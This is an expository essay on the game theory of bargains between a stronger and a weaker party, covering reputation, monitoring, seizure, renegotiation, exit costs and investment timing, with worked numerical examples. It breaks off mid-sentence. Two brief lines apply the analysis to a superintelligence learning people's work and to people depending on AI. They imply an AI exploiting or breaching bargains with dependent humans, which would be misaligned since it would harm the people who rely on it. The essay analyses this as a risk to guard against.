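The proof also assumes that partners see exactly what the long-run player did. Often they see only a result, such as a late shipment or a faulty product, that could have come from bad luck. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) showed that under these conditions a reputation for behaviour that isn't in a player's short-term interest can't last forever.

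In an example from an earlier (2003) version of their paper, the long-run player gets 2 if she is honest with a partner who relies on her and 3 if she cheats him. If he holds back, she gets 0 by being honest and 1 by cheating. Suppose honesty produces a good result 80% of the time and cheating produces one 40% of the time. If everyone knows she is an ordinary self-interested player, her highest equilibrium average under their formula is 1.5, however patient she is. To keep her honest, partners must sometimes respond to bad results that were not her fault.

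A small chance that she is committed to honesty can raise her average payoff to nearly 2 if she is patient enough. But Cripps and colleagues proved that her partners' belief that she is committed eventually falls to zero with probability 1. If the belief lasted forever, her partners would have to see no long-run difference between her behaviour and a committed player's, so they would come to expect honesty from her whether or not she was committed. They would then put a bad result down to luck, and she would lose almost nothing by cheating once. She would therefore cheat now and then, and over time the results would show her partners that she was not committed.

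This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine, whose guarantee is about the average payoff calculated from the start. At δ = 0.9, the first ten rounds carry 65% of the weight in that average. The long-run player can do very well early on and lose her reputation later, when her payoffs hardly affect the average. A merchant who first trades with her in round fifty therefore shouldn't rely on the guarantee.

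Once the reputation is gone, play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows that the long-run player is self-interested. That equilibrium may still involve some cooperation if she would lose enough future trade by cheating. The weaker party can then once again rely only on the stronger party's incentives.

Wolitzky describes two ways reputations can persist. If a new type of player has a small chance of taking over in each round, as when a firm changes its managers, partners never become certain which type they are dealing with. Reputations also persist if partners remember only recent events. In a model of this case by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, partners trust the long-run player more the longer it is since she last exploited anyone. Once her visible record is clean, she exploits them again and the cycle restarts, so a clean record that covers only a few years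 is a warning sign.

### Signs that a bargain will fail

At x = 4 and δ = 0.9, the stronger party gains 6 now by breaching and loses 4 − p in every later round. The present value of those losses is 9(4 − p). The table shows how often breaches can stay hidden, and how much more valuable than usual a round can be, before breaching becomes worthwhile.

| p | Present value of the trade lost | Smallest share of breaches the weaker party must notice | Largest value of a single round at which the bargain holds |
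|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 1 in 6 | 60 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 in 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 in 3 | 15 |

The stronger party loses nothing from a breach that nobody notices. If p is 0, the weaker party needs to notice only one breach in six to deter cheating, because the stronger party loses so much when it is caught. If p is 3, it must notice two in three. Shapiro found that a chance γ of missing a change in quality has the same effect as raising the interest rate from r to r / (1 − γ). If buyers miss half of all cheating, sellers therefore behave as if the interest rate had doubled.

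Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. Suppose the stronger party can take all 10 in every round until the weaker party finds out, after which it gets nothing. If this takes four rounds, cheating is worth 34.4, which is less than the 40 from keeping the bargain. If it takes five, cheating is worth 41. The stronger party may therefore cheat on agreements about things that are hard to inspect, even when it depends heavily on the trade.

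The last column of the table covers a round worth far more than usual, assuming that the stronger party is still entitled to 40% of the value and would gain the other 60% by a breach. If p is 0, the bargain holds in a round worth 60, but if p is 3, it fails in any round worth more than 15. A king who has dealt honestly with ordinary cargoes for years may still seize a treasure ship, so his record is weak evidence of what he will do when one arrives.

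Klein and Leffler point out that no price premium, however high, will keep a firm honest in what everyone knows to be its last period. Cooperation then unravels from that period backward, as it does in a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. If customers know only that firms don't last forever, a premium can still work, although some customers will be cheated by firms that are about to close.

Even an uncertain ending can break a bargain if it becomes likely enough. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a political crisis adds a one-in-five chance in each round that the relationship will end before the next. The effective δ falls to 0.72, which is still above the 0.6 the stronger party needs if p is 0, but below the 0.75 it needs if p is 2.

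Kreps suggested a way for a business to outlast its owners. A seller who will trade for only one round buys the firm's name, serves his customers, and sells the name to the next owner. If he is honest, he recovers what he paid for the name and keeps his profit of 1. If he abuses his customers' trust, he makes 2, but the name becomes worthless. He therefore stays honest if the name cost him more than 1. The arrangement works only while each owner expects to find a buyer. An owner who has no successor, or doesn't care what the successor will pay, has the same incentive to cheat as any seller in his last round.

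## Checking whether the stronger party can take what is withheld

Buyers in Kreps's trust game keep their money when they stop trusting the seller, but villagers who stop trusting an armed caravan may still lose their goods, because the caravan can seize the goods by force. The caravan's p then includes the value of what it seizes minus the cost of seizing it.

*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) examines this problem in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen carried cloth, tobacco and gin inland and brought back ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for European exporters on the Angolan coast. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, though some had thousands. Most of the villages they visited had no defences and could get guns only from the caravans, which rarely supplied any.

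Whether a boycott works here depends on who can move. A merchant who avoids a king's port takes his cargo with him. Villagers can refuse to deal with traders who have robbed them, but they can't move their village out of the caravan's way, so the traders can come back and rob them again.

### The game between village and caravan

In Leeson's model, the village moves first, keeping either a large stock of goods or little more than it needs to live on. The caravan then chooses whether to stay at home, trade or plunder, and plunder always succeeds. Leeson specifies only how each side ranks the outcomes, so the numbers below are illustrative. The village's payoff comes first, and the caravan's is net of travel costs.

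| Village's stock | Caravan stays home | Caravan trades | Caravan plunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4, 3 | 8, 6 | −4, 10 |
| Small | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | −2, 2 |

If the stock is large, the caravan plunders it and gets 10. If the stock is small, neither trade nor plunder is worth the journey, so the caravan stays at home. The village therefore keeps a small stock and gets 2, although both sides would do much better by trading a large one.

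Credit solves this problem. The caravan hands over its cloth now in return for ivory or rubber that nobody has collected yet, so the village can keep a small stock and still trade on a large scale. The village gets 8, and the caravan gets its 6 one period late, which is worth 6δ. For the caravan, this is better than staying at home if δ is above 1/2. Plunder would still bring only 2, because most of the villagers' wealth is still in the forest when the armed men arrive. The cloth, alcohol and tobacco are also hard to steal back, because the villagers use them up quickly.

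A caravan that has paid in advance also has a reason to keep the villagers alive and well, since a ruined village can't collect ivory. Leeson argues that the caravan would also protect them from other caravans, but the evidence for this is weak. Leeson's example is an attack on three caravans that chiefs and traders from Bihe instigated over their own business dealings, not over raids on villages that owed them goods.

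Credit also tempts the village to take the cloth and deliver nothing. In the model, the caravan responds by returning and plundering whatever it finds. One trader took ten men and ten goats from a chief who couldn't repay him. With the numbers above, the village gets 8 if it delivers and 8 − 2δ if it doesn't, so it delivers. But both payoffs start from 8, which assumes that collecting the ivory takes no work. If avoiding that work is worth more than 2δ to the village, it would do better to default and accept the raid. Because the village keeps only a small stock, plunder is unattractive to the caravan but also a weak penalty for default. The prospect of more credit might lead the village to repay, but Leeson deliberately built a model that doesn't rely on repeated dealings.

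Suppose the running example also includes credit, so that the stronger party pays 6 in advance and receives goods worth 10 a round later. At δ = 0.9, each exchange is worth 9 − 6 = 3 to the stronger party, a quarter less than its usual share. Trading in every round is worth 30, while seizing a stock worth 2 in every round is worth only 20, so the stronger party prefers to trade. It would prefer to seize the stock if the weaker party stored more than 3 each round.

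### Tribute as a risk premium

Credit protects a village less when its wealth is slaves and livestock, which it can't leave uncollected in the forest. Suppose plunder would bring the caravan 4 instead of 2. Trading on credit is worth 6δ, so caravans with a δ above 2/3 trade and the others raid.

Leeson argues that villages coped with this risk by demanding tribute before trade could begin. Tribute works more like an insurance premium than a deterrent, because caravans that intend to rob the village won't pay it, and patient caravans cover the losses that impatient ones cause. The patient caravans pay because they can't use force to make a village trade on credit in goods that don't exist yet.

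With δ at 0.9, trade is worth 5.4 to a caravan and plunder is worth 4, so the caravan will pay at most 1.4 in tribute. If the village loses 4 in each raid, tribute covers its losses only if at least 74% of the caravans that come are willing to trade. Villages often took tribute in forms that raiders couldn't steal later or wouldn't want, such as an ox to eat at once or a European watch.

### How far travellers' accounts support the model

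Leeson relied on the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. They are fairly good witnesses to what people did. Several described advances of goods, slow repayment and demands for tribute, and Paul Pogge wrote that traders waited "months and years" for their debtors to deliver.

The travellers' accounts are weaker evidence of why people did these things. Pogge thought villagers would have little inclination to gather produce without payment in advance, but that claim is about their willingness to work, not robbery. People with nothing to live on during a long elephant hunt might need an advance even from a peaceful trader. Tribute may also have other explanations, since some chiefs controlled the only canoe at a river crossing, or the guides to the next village, and could have charged a toll without threatening raids.

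Leeson's best evidence is probably that reports rarely mention credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a major part of the trade, but often do in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. That fits the model, because raiders can seize slaves on the spot but not uncollected rubber. However, Leeson's travellers mostly visited in the second half of the century, so earlier reports of credit may be rare partly because fewer travellers were there to see it.

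The same travellers reported plenty of robbery. Verney Cameron wrote that caravans profited by "rapine and robbery" where people had no guns. This is consistent with the model if some caravans were impatient, but nobody measured their patience, so the model could fit almost any mixture of trade and raiding. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior supplied nearly $4 million a year of Angola's legitimate exports. Large-scale trade with dangerous partners was clearly possible, but the accounts don't show how many raids credit prevented.

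### Why a robber might leave something behind

A robber may also hold back because he plans to return. In China in the 1920s, most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, although Feng taxed them heavily year after year. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained this preference by arguing that a "stationary bandit" wants his victims to keep producing. McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, argued that a bandit who takes only a known percentage and keeps order ends up with more than he could get by roving.

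Suppose people produce 10 a year when nobody taxes them, and 1 less for every ten percentage points of tax. A tax rate t then raises 10t(1 − t), which is highest at 50%, when people produce 5 and the bandit takes 2.5. He could instead wait for the harvest and take all 5, but then nobody would plant again. Taxing every year is worth 2.5 / (1 − δ) to him, which is more than 5 if δ is above 1/2. A less patient bandit takes everything. Olson argued that a ruler who expects a short reign will likewise confiscate any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in the time he has left.

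If the people had an agreement with him for a 20% tax, they would produce 8, pay 1.6 and keep 6.4. If he breaks the agreement and charges 50%, he gets 2.5 a year from then on and they keep only 2.5. His p is therefore 2.5, so however patient he is, he will not keep to an agreement that gives him 1.6. Because he wants future output, he will not seize the whole harvest, but he will still raise the tax above the agreed rate. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and wrote that an autocrat's promises are "never completely credible".

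There is good evidence that armed groups take more when they expect to lose control. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024) studied a 2009 military operation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The army drove a rebel group, the FDLR, out of villages it had been taxing, but was too weak to protect them afterwards. The rebels moved into the surrounding forest and began robbing the villagers they had taxed. The yearly chance of a kidnapping in a targeted village rose by 24 percentage points and the chance of plunder by 10, and the attacks continued for four to five years. The rebels avoided villages where the army was present, and Henn and colleagues concluded that they wanted loot, not revenge. A villager explained that armed men who don't hold a village for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save". The rebels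 had already been taking a lot before the operation, about $17,900 a year in tax from the average targeted village.

Even output may not be safe if the stronger party wants something other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power. Such a ruler might also keep his subjects poor for fear that a richer and freer society would overthrow him.

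### When the weak can stay away

Traders who can stay at home have much more influence over their terms. Anderson and Young (2000), in *Trade Implies Law*, studied markets that traders must pay to reach. Without law, a trader who has already paid for the journey is open to hold-up. A stronger partner can demand better terms because the trader cannot recover the cost by refusing to trade.

In a simple example, a good costs 10 in the buyers' country and nothing in the sellers' country. There are 100 possible buyers and 100 possible sellers, and in each group the cost of reaching the market ranges evenly from 0 to 10. If the law enforces prices agreed in advance, the price settles at 5, and 50 buyers and 50 sellers come. If there is no such law and the sellers can force the price up to 9 once the buyers have arrived, only the 10 buyers with travel costs below 1 will come. 30 sellers still come,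 so each has a one-in-three chance of a sale and earns 3 on average before travel costs. The sellers would earn more under a law that stopped them from exploiting the buyers.

Anderson and Young showed that, with evenly spread costs like these, every trader prefers law, whatever the balance of bargaining power, if the numbers of buyers and sellers respond equally to price. If one side responds more strongly, every trader still prefers law when the costs of reaching the market are high enough.

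The sellers lose from their own strength because they compete with each other for the few buyers who come. A single stronger party doesn't have this problem. In the same market, a monopoly trader would buy 25 units at 2.5, sell them at 7.5 and earn 125 a round. It could instead earn 250 once by exploiting everyone who had already arrived, but it would then lose all future trade. It would keep to its announced prices if its discount factor δ were above 1/2. However, it might oppose the introduction of law, because law would let buyers and sellers trade without it.

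The model assumes away theft by counting spending on prevention among the traders' costs. A buyer who stays at home therefore keeps his money, whereas staying at home did not protect Leeson's villagers from the caravan. A later model, in Anderson's *N-S Trade with Weak Institutions* (2017), lets people in a poor country rob shipments travelling to or from a rich one. The rich country usually gains from policing the trade. The poor country usually loses, partly because would-be robbers go back to producing exports, which lowers the price their country gets for those goods. The poor country may even do better without trade, so freedom to stay away doesn't always lead to law that both sides want.

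### Sorting what the weaker party supplies

To estimate p, it helps to ask what the stronger party would still have if the weaker party refused to do anything more for it. It would still have the land and stored goods. It could also keep routine labour going under guard, though guarding it takes resources. But it would get a person's hidden knowledge, or careful effort that nobody can monitor, only if that person were willing to supply it.

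Such differences seem to have influenced where states emerged. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) used data covering several thousand years and found that growing cereals led to more hierarchical societies, while more productive land had no similar effect. Farmers harvest grain in season and store it, so a tax collector knows when and where to find it, whereas many root crops can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat them.

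Hiding a product doesn't necessarily protect the person who makes it. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, collected histories of 239 villages and 411 mining sites in eastern Congo. In 2000, the price of coltan, a bulky mineral used in electronics, rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Armed groups settled at the coltan mines and taxed the output, which is hard to hide because a miner produces about 20 kilograms a day.

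A day's output of gold weighs between 0.1 and 10 grams, and miners routinely hide it. When the price of gold rose, armed groups settled in the villages where the miners' families lived. Instead of taxing the gold, they sold work permits and taxed people and food markets. An estimate of p should therefore include what the stronger party can take from people as well as from their output.

The table applies this sorting to the running example, where the bargain holds at δ = 0.9 if p is at most 3.33. The costs and yields are made up, and in every row the stronger party has no other source of income.

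| What the weaker party supplies | What force would bring per round | Cost of using force per round | p | Does the bargain hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land that others can farm equally well | 10 | 1 | 9 | No |
| A stock worth 20, which can be seized once | 2 on average | close to 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Routine labour | 6 | 3 | 3 | Only just |
| Hidden knowledge or effort that can't be monitored | close to 0 | no use of force pays | 0 | Yes |

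The stock counts as only 2 because the stronger party can seize it once, in the first round after the breach, and the average spreads 20 over all later rounds. The stock is worth more to a less patient party. At δ = 0.7 it adds 6 to p, but the bargain holds only if p is at most 1.43. A large store of goods is therefore especially dangerous with an impatient partner, whereas land is dangerous with patient partners too.

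The estimate for routine labour depends heavily on the cost of guarding people. Olson noted that hunter-gatherers had little reason to take captives, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own food to pay for guarding them. In the table, forced labour produces less than willing labour, and guards and food cost 3. If cheaper surveillance cut that cost to 2, p would rise to 4 and the bargain would fail at every δ, even though the work had not changed.

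A good can also become easier to seize over time. Wild rubber was fairly safe from Leeson's caravans because they soon moved on. From the 1890s, agents of King Leopold's Congo Free State stayed and took families hostage to force villagers to gather it. Early signs of such a change include the stronger party building guard posts, insisting on larger stocks, or having its own people learn the work. A superintelligence might learn the work much faster than any human partner could.

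Most weaker parties supply a mixture, and adding up separate estimates for each part can be misleading. A government that seizes a foreign company's mine gains little if only the company's engineers can run it. Suppose half of the 10 comes from equipment and half from the engineers' skill. If the equipment works without the engineers, seizing it brings nearly 5 a round and the bargain fails. If it doesn't, p is close to 0. The company is safer when its engineers are hard to replace, so training local staff to do their jobs could remove that protection.

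## Checking whether the weaker party would really stop cooperating

A mining company that keeps its irreplaceable engineers at home after a seizure gives up its own earnings too. If the government offers a year later to restore the old terms, the company might well accept. A government that expects this has little to fear from seizing the mine.

The running example has the same problem. After a breach, the weaker party can vow never to deal with the stronger party again, but keeping that vow would leave both with nothing. If they resume the old bargain, the stronger party gets 4 a round and the weaker party gets 6, so both prefer to resume. But if the stronger party expects this, it does better by breaching. It gets 10 now and a bargain worth 40 from the next round on, for a total of 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, compared with 40 for keeping its word.

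A shorter suspension is less drastic but has the same weakness. Suspending trade for two rounds would deter a breach, because breaching would be worth 10 + 0.9³ × 40 ≈ 39.2, less than the 40 from continued cooperation. But after a breach, both sides would still gain by resuming trade immediately.

### Agreements that survive renegotiation

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) gives an example in which two players meet twice. Each gets 4 if both cooperate, but a player who cheats on a cooperator gets 5. The one-round game also has two equilibria, one that gives each player 3 and another that gives each player 1. The players could agree to cooperate in the first round, then play the better equilibrium if both kept their word and the worse one if either cheated. A cheater would gain 1 now and lose 2 later. But if the players can talk again before the second round, they will choose the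 better equilibrium whatever has happened. Cheating then loses them nothing, so cooperation in the first round fails. Each player ends up with 3 + 3 instead of 4 + 3.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that players who can talk after a breach are unlikely to carry out a punishment that hurts them both. They called a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no possible continuation of it is better for both players than another. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently reached the same definition.

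For patient players, Farrell and Maskin found a fairly simple test. Each player's breach needs a response that meets two conditions:

- The offender gets less than the agreement gave him, even if he resists as well as he can.
- The victim gets at least as much as the agreement gave her.

Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, later found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

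The prisoner's dilemma passes this test. In Farrell and Maskin's version, mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1. A player who cheats can be punished by having to cooperate for one round while the victim defects. The victim gets 3 in that round, more than the 2 she would get by forgiving him, so she has no reason to let him off. He accepts −1 because mutual cooperation resumes afterwards. This punishment deters cheating if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as when the threat is permanent defection.

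Very unequal bargains are harder to sustain. Farrell and Maskin found that when two firms share a monopoly profit, each needs more than a ninth of it for the bargain to hold if they compete by choosing how much to produce, and almost a third if they compete on price. A firm with a tiny share has little to lose by cheating, and its rival can't reduce its profit further without giving up some of its own large share.

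Simply refusing to trade fails the test because it cuts the weaker party's payoff from 6 to 0, as well as the stronger party's from 4 to 0. The weaker party needs a response that hurts the stronger party without hurting itself.

In another example from Ray's notes, the size of a loan depends on whether the lender would carry out its threat to punish a default. The lender can insist that the next loan go into a project that earns the borrower less but repays the lender just as well. Carrying out this threat costs the lender nothing, so it is credible and supports larger and larger loans. Eventually the loans become too large for the worse project. Punishing a default would then mean lending less, so the lender would rather forgive it. The threat is no longer credible, loans drop back to their original size, and the process starts again.

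### Making the offender pay

A fine paid to the victim can solve the problem. Suppose that after a breach the weaker party supplies nothing until the stronger party has paid a fine F, and that trade resumes in the round in which it pays. The stronger party then gets 10 in the round of the breach and 40 − F from the next round on. The fine deters it if

10 + 0.9(40 − F) ≤ 40,

so F must be at least about 6.7. That is slightly more than the 6 gained by the breach, because the fine comes a round later. The two sides no longer both gain by cancelling the penalty, since the weaker party would lose the fine.

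The stronger party will pay a fine of at most 40, because resuming the bargain is worth 40 to it. If it still earns p a round while trade stops, it will pay at most 40 − 10p. That limit is 10 when p is 3 and 6.7 when p is 3.33. A fine must be at least 6.7 to deter a breach, so when p is above 3.33, the stronger party will not pay a fine large enough to deter one. The earlier calculation, which assumed that the weaker party would never relent, gave the same ceiling on p.

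Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, proved a general result of this kind. If two players can pay each other and are rich and patient enough, they can reach an agreement that they would never both prefer to replace with another weakly renegotiation-proof agreement, even after a breach. Such agreements also waste almost nothing. The wealth requirement is demanding, because the proof assumes that each player has more than three times the game's largest payoff available every round, which would be more than 30 in the running example. A stronger party may well have that much, but the fine protects the weaker party only if the stronger party is willing to pay it.

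Baliga and Evans considered whether an offender might refuse to pay because the terms seem unfair. They replied that it isn't clear the terms are unfair to someone who broke an agreement he entered voluntarily, and they also assumed that players care only about their own payoffs. A government that has just seized a mine might still think the terms are unfair.

Cartels have used compensation schemes like this, according to *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013). In that paper's model, an offender who doesn't pay faces one round of punishment and then a lower fine. The weaker party in the running example can't lower its demand very far, because if it would accept less than 6.7 after a round without trade, it would have done better to forgive the breach and resume trading at once.

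The parties could also collect the penalty in advance. In *Refundable Deposits* (2026), players post deposits and lose them if they break the agreement. A deposit worth 6.7 in the next round would cancel the gain from a breach even if the weaker party resumed trade immediately. However, the deposit has to be held where the stronger party can't reach it, and a weaker party may not know of such a place.

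### How much agreement to expect after a betrayal

Renegotiation-proofness assumes that two people who have just fallen out can agree on whatever is best for both. Pearce argued in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* that what players expect and which statements they believe must depend on what has happened between them. A king who robbed a merchant last year can promise not to do it again, but the merchant has less reason to believe him than before the robbery.

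Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, objected that the standard approach leaves no room for players to disagree. People often do badly during disputes, as when workers strike or their employers lock them out. The published version, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (2013), concluded that the best play under agreement generally requires worse play under disagreement. In their theory, players bargain at the start of each round. They do reach agreement, but the gains they share are measured against what each would get without one.

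An offer to make peace can also be risky for the side that makes it. Safronov and Strulovici (2017), in *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms*, imagined two players stuck in an outcome that both dislike. If either proposes something better, the other can reject it and move to an outcome that rewards the rejecter and penalises the proposer, so neither makes a proposal and the bad outcome continues. They found that for patient players in games with a lot of conflict, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the chance to renegotiate rules out none of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows. It rules out many bad outcomes when the players' interests are closer.

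A threat to stop cooperating may therefore be more credible than Farrell and Maskin's test suggests. But if bargaining depends on what happens during a dispute, the side that suffers more from the dispute is at a disadvantage. Suppose the parties in the running example split the gain from agreeing equally. If each would get 0 a round without an agreement, each gets 5 with one. If the weaker party would instead lose 4 a round without an agreement, the gain from agreeing rises to 14. Each party then gets 7 more than it would without an agreement, so the stronger party ends up with 7 and the weaker party with 3, which is 2 less than before even though nobody has broken a promise.

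The stronger party's bargaining power may reduce how much the two parties produce as well as change how they share it. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, studied an employer who can't be legally forced to pay a bonus. The more bargaining power the employer has, the smaller the bonus it can credibly promise, so the worker makes less effort.

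### What refusing costs the weaker party

The calculations of the fine assumed that the weaker party's payoff falls no lower than 0 when it refuses to trade. But a village that has given up farming to collect rubber may go hungry if it stops dealing with the caravan that brings its food. The exit cost, d, is how far below 0 the weaker party's payoff falls in each round that it refuses to cooperate.

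Suppose the stronger party has broken the agreement and offers to resume the old terms without paying a fine. For the weaker party, accepting is worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60. If it holds out for one round, it loses d now, and if the stronger party then pays, it gets F plus a bargain worth 60 a round later. Holding out is at least as good if

−d + 0.9(F + 60) ≥ 60,

or 0.9F ≥ 6 + d. Since the stronger party will pay at most 40, the left-hand side can't exceed 36, so the threat fails once d is above 30. The limit is lower if the stronger party has other income:

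| What the stronger party earns per round while trade stops (p) | Largest fine it will pay | Largest d at which the weaker party will hold out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 21 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |

Even these limits are too high if the stronger party takes more than one round to give in. If p is 0 but the stronger party takes two rounds to pay the full 40, the largest d falls from 30 to about 11. If it takes four rounds, the largest d is 1.6. Waiting five rounds isn't worthwhile even for a weaker party with no exit cost.

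An estimate of what the stronger party would lose if the weaker party left is not enough to show that a bargain is safe, because the weaker party may not leave. When d is 35 and p is 0, the stronger party would lose a bargain worth 40 if the weaker party left for good. But the weaker party would rather forgive a breach than hold out for even the largest fine. If the stronger party knows this, it can take the extra 6 and offer to resume. The same caution applies when people come to depend on AI.

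The stronger party must still make the breach look like an exception. The weaker party values forgiveness at 60 only because it expects the old terms to hold afterwards. If it expects a breach in every later round, resuming cooperation is worth nothing to it, and at any d up to 90 it would hold out for a round to get a fine of 40 and the old terms back. So a dependent party may be easier to exploit through occasional breaches, each followed by an apology, than through constant ones.

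Exit costs also weaken Friedman's threat of permanent refusal, because refusing is now worse for the weaker party than being robbed. If it supplies its goods and loses them all, it gets 0, but if it refuses, it gets −d. If it has no hope of restoring the bargain, it will keep supplying, and the stronger party can take all 10 every round.

Since d matters so much, a stronger party has a reason to increase it. It might offer cheap food until the village stops farming, or insist on being the only supplier of an essential tool. Such arrangements may be innocent, and the weaker party may gain from them for years, but they deserve suspicion if they end the weaker party's own production. Another bad sign is a history of suspensions that ended without compensation.

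### Withdrawing a little at a time

Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that some threats "are bound to look like bluffs", and a dependent party's threat to refuse completely is probably one of them. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1980) discusses a similar problem in foreign aid. Ending a whole aid programme may be so painful for both governments that the recipient doesn't take the threat seriously. The donor can instead make a small cut for each small misuse of funds. The threat to make the first few cuts is believable because they serve as a lesson and none of them leaves the recipient helpless.

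A weaker party can use the same method, but it must be willing to withdraw much of its cooperation. If everyone knows it will never withdraw more than half, the stronger party can seize the remaining half every round and get 5, which is more than the agreed 4. To hold p to 3.33, the weaker party must be ready to withdraw at least two-thirds. A small first cut is easy to believe, but it deters a determined partner only if the later cuts are credible too.

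The stronger party can also defect in steps. Schelling pointed out that someone who faces one large threat can carry out the forbidden act bit by bit, so that no single step seems to justify the response. The weaker party can counter this fairly well by cutting its cooperation a little in response to each step.

### Leaving the break to chance

In a later chapter of the same book, Schelling described threats whose outcome the threatener doesn't fully control. If one of two people in a boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over", the other won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the threat is much more persuasive, because he only has to accept some risk of disaster, not choose it.

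For a weaker party, the disaster is a permanent end to the dealings. Suppose each breach has a probability q of ending them for good, and that otherwise trade resumes at once without a fine. If p is 0, this risk deters a breach when 10 + 0.9(1 − q) × 40 ≤ 40, so q must be at least one in six. The risk might come from members of the weaker side who walk out in anger and whom their leaders can't bring back. Schelling noted that such a threat remains credible even when nothing goes wrong, just as surviving one game of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

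The weaker party may have much more to lose than the stronger one. If d is 10, a permanent break means the weaker party loses the 60 it would have earned and another 100 in exit costs, while the stronger party loses 40. A one-in-six risk of a break is then an expected loss of about 27 for the weaker party and 7 for the stronger. The weaker party's leaders will therefore be tempted to calm their members down, and if the stronger party expects them to succeed, it has little to fear. If p is 3, the required risk rises to two in three, which makes a break more likely than not.

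Schelling was mainly writing about nuclear war, in which both sides could lose everything. Strategists still use his idea. Seibt (2026) applied it to the defence of Taiwan but warned that it is precarious because it depends on how Chinese leaders calculate the risk.

### Automatic rules and reserves

A rule that ends cooperation automatically is meant to remove the temptation to forgive. Schelling gives the example of trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock system, so a robber has no reason to threaten the driver. Such a rule should leave as little as possible to judgement, because if the limits are vague, both sides will want to decide that nobody has crossed them. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, said it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. Schelling thought this promise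 implausible because the agency had never fixed the amounts countries would otherwise have received, so nobody could check whether it had kept its word.

Precise rules have drawbacks too. The stronger party can do anything just short of the limit, and a false alarm can trigger the rule. If there is a 5% chance in each round that a false alarm ends the bargain permanently, the effective δ falls from 0.9 to 0.855, and the bargain's value to the weaker party falls from 60 to 41, before subtracting any losses from exit. If the weaker party can repeal the rule quickly, the stronger party will ask it to, so the rule is barely more credible than a promise.

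Reserves, by contrast, make refusing less painful. When p is 0 and d is 35, savings that cover just over 5 of one round's loss, less than the weaker party earns from one round of trade, are enough to make holding out for the largest fine worthwhile. But if the stronger party can wait, the savings have to last longer. Covering the full 35 for three rounds takes 105, which is what the weaker party earns in seventeen and a half rounds.

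A large reserve may also be worth stealing, as it was in the villages that Leeson studied. The safest reserves are therefore ones that the stronger party can't easily carry off, such as fields that the village still knows how to farm. But to maintain this kind of reserve, people have to keep farming even in years when it would be cheaper to buy food from the caravan.

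## Scheduling the exchange when assets can be seized

A company that digs a mine abroad can't take the mine home. Before the company digs, the host government wants its money and skill, and the company can still go elsewhere. Once the mine is running, the government can raise taxes or seize it, and the company can no longer make its best threat, which was not to dig. The host government is therefore the stronger party, however rich the company may be. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the terms that attracted the company go out of date once it has invested.

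A government can use its advantage over a foreign investor without seizing anything, for example by raising taxes. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) gives the example of Britain, which changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982.

Economists first applied Vernon's idea to natural resources. Christensen (2010), in *Democracy and Expropriations*, explains why mines and wells are good targets for seizure. The company spends most of the money at the start, the ore can't be moved, and most developing countries can learn to run a mine that is already working. Copper carries no trademark, so it sells at the world price whoever mines it. The idea applies less clearly to factories. In the Mexican car industry, local firms came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them, so bargaining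 power may even have shifted towards the foreigners.

### Know-how that the company can withdraw

In 1984 Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz described a defence against seizure that works even if the two sides deal only once. If the government seizes the plant, the company can call home the managers who know how to run it.

Suppose the most efficient plant has 10 units of capital, and each unit costs 1 a year, which the government must let the company earn back. Without the company's managers, the plant would produce 6 less a year whatever its size. If the company builds all 10 units, the government will seize the plant, because it saves 10 a year and loses only 6. If the company builds 6 units, the government gains nothing by seizing the plant, so the company stops at 6. In models of this kind no plant is ever seized, but everyone is poorer than if the government could make a binding promise.

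Thomas and Worrall found the timing in this model rather forced, because the government has to decide about seizure before the company has committed its managers. Training local staff also weakens the protection those managers give the company. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, point out that goods from the company's other factories protect it for longer, because the company has to keep sending them.

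### Building in stages

In Thomas and Worrall's model, a company decides how much new investment to make in each round, and output depends on both that investment and luck. The government can then take either the agreed amount or the entire output. If it takes everything, the company never invests again. In the basic version, the capital wears out in one round, so the government can seize only the current output.

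The government keeps the agreement if

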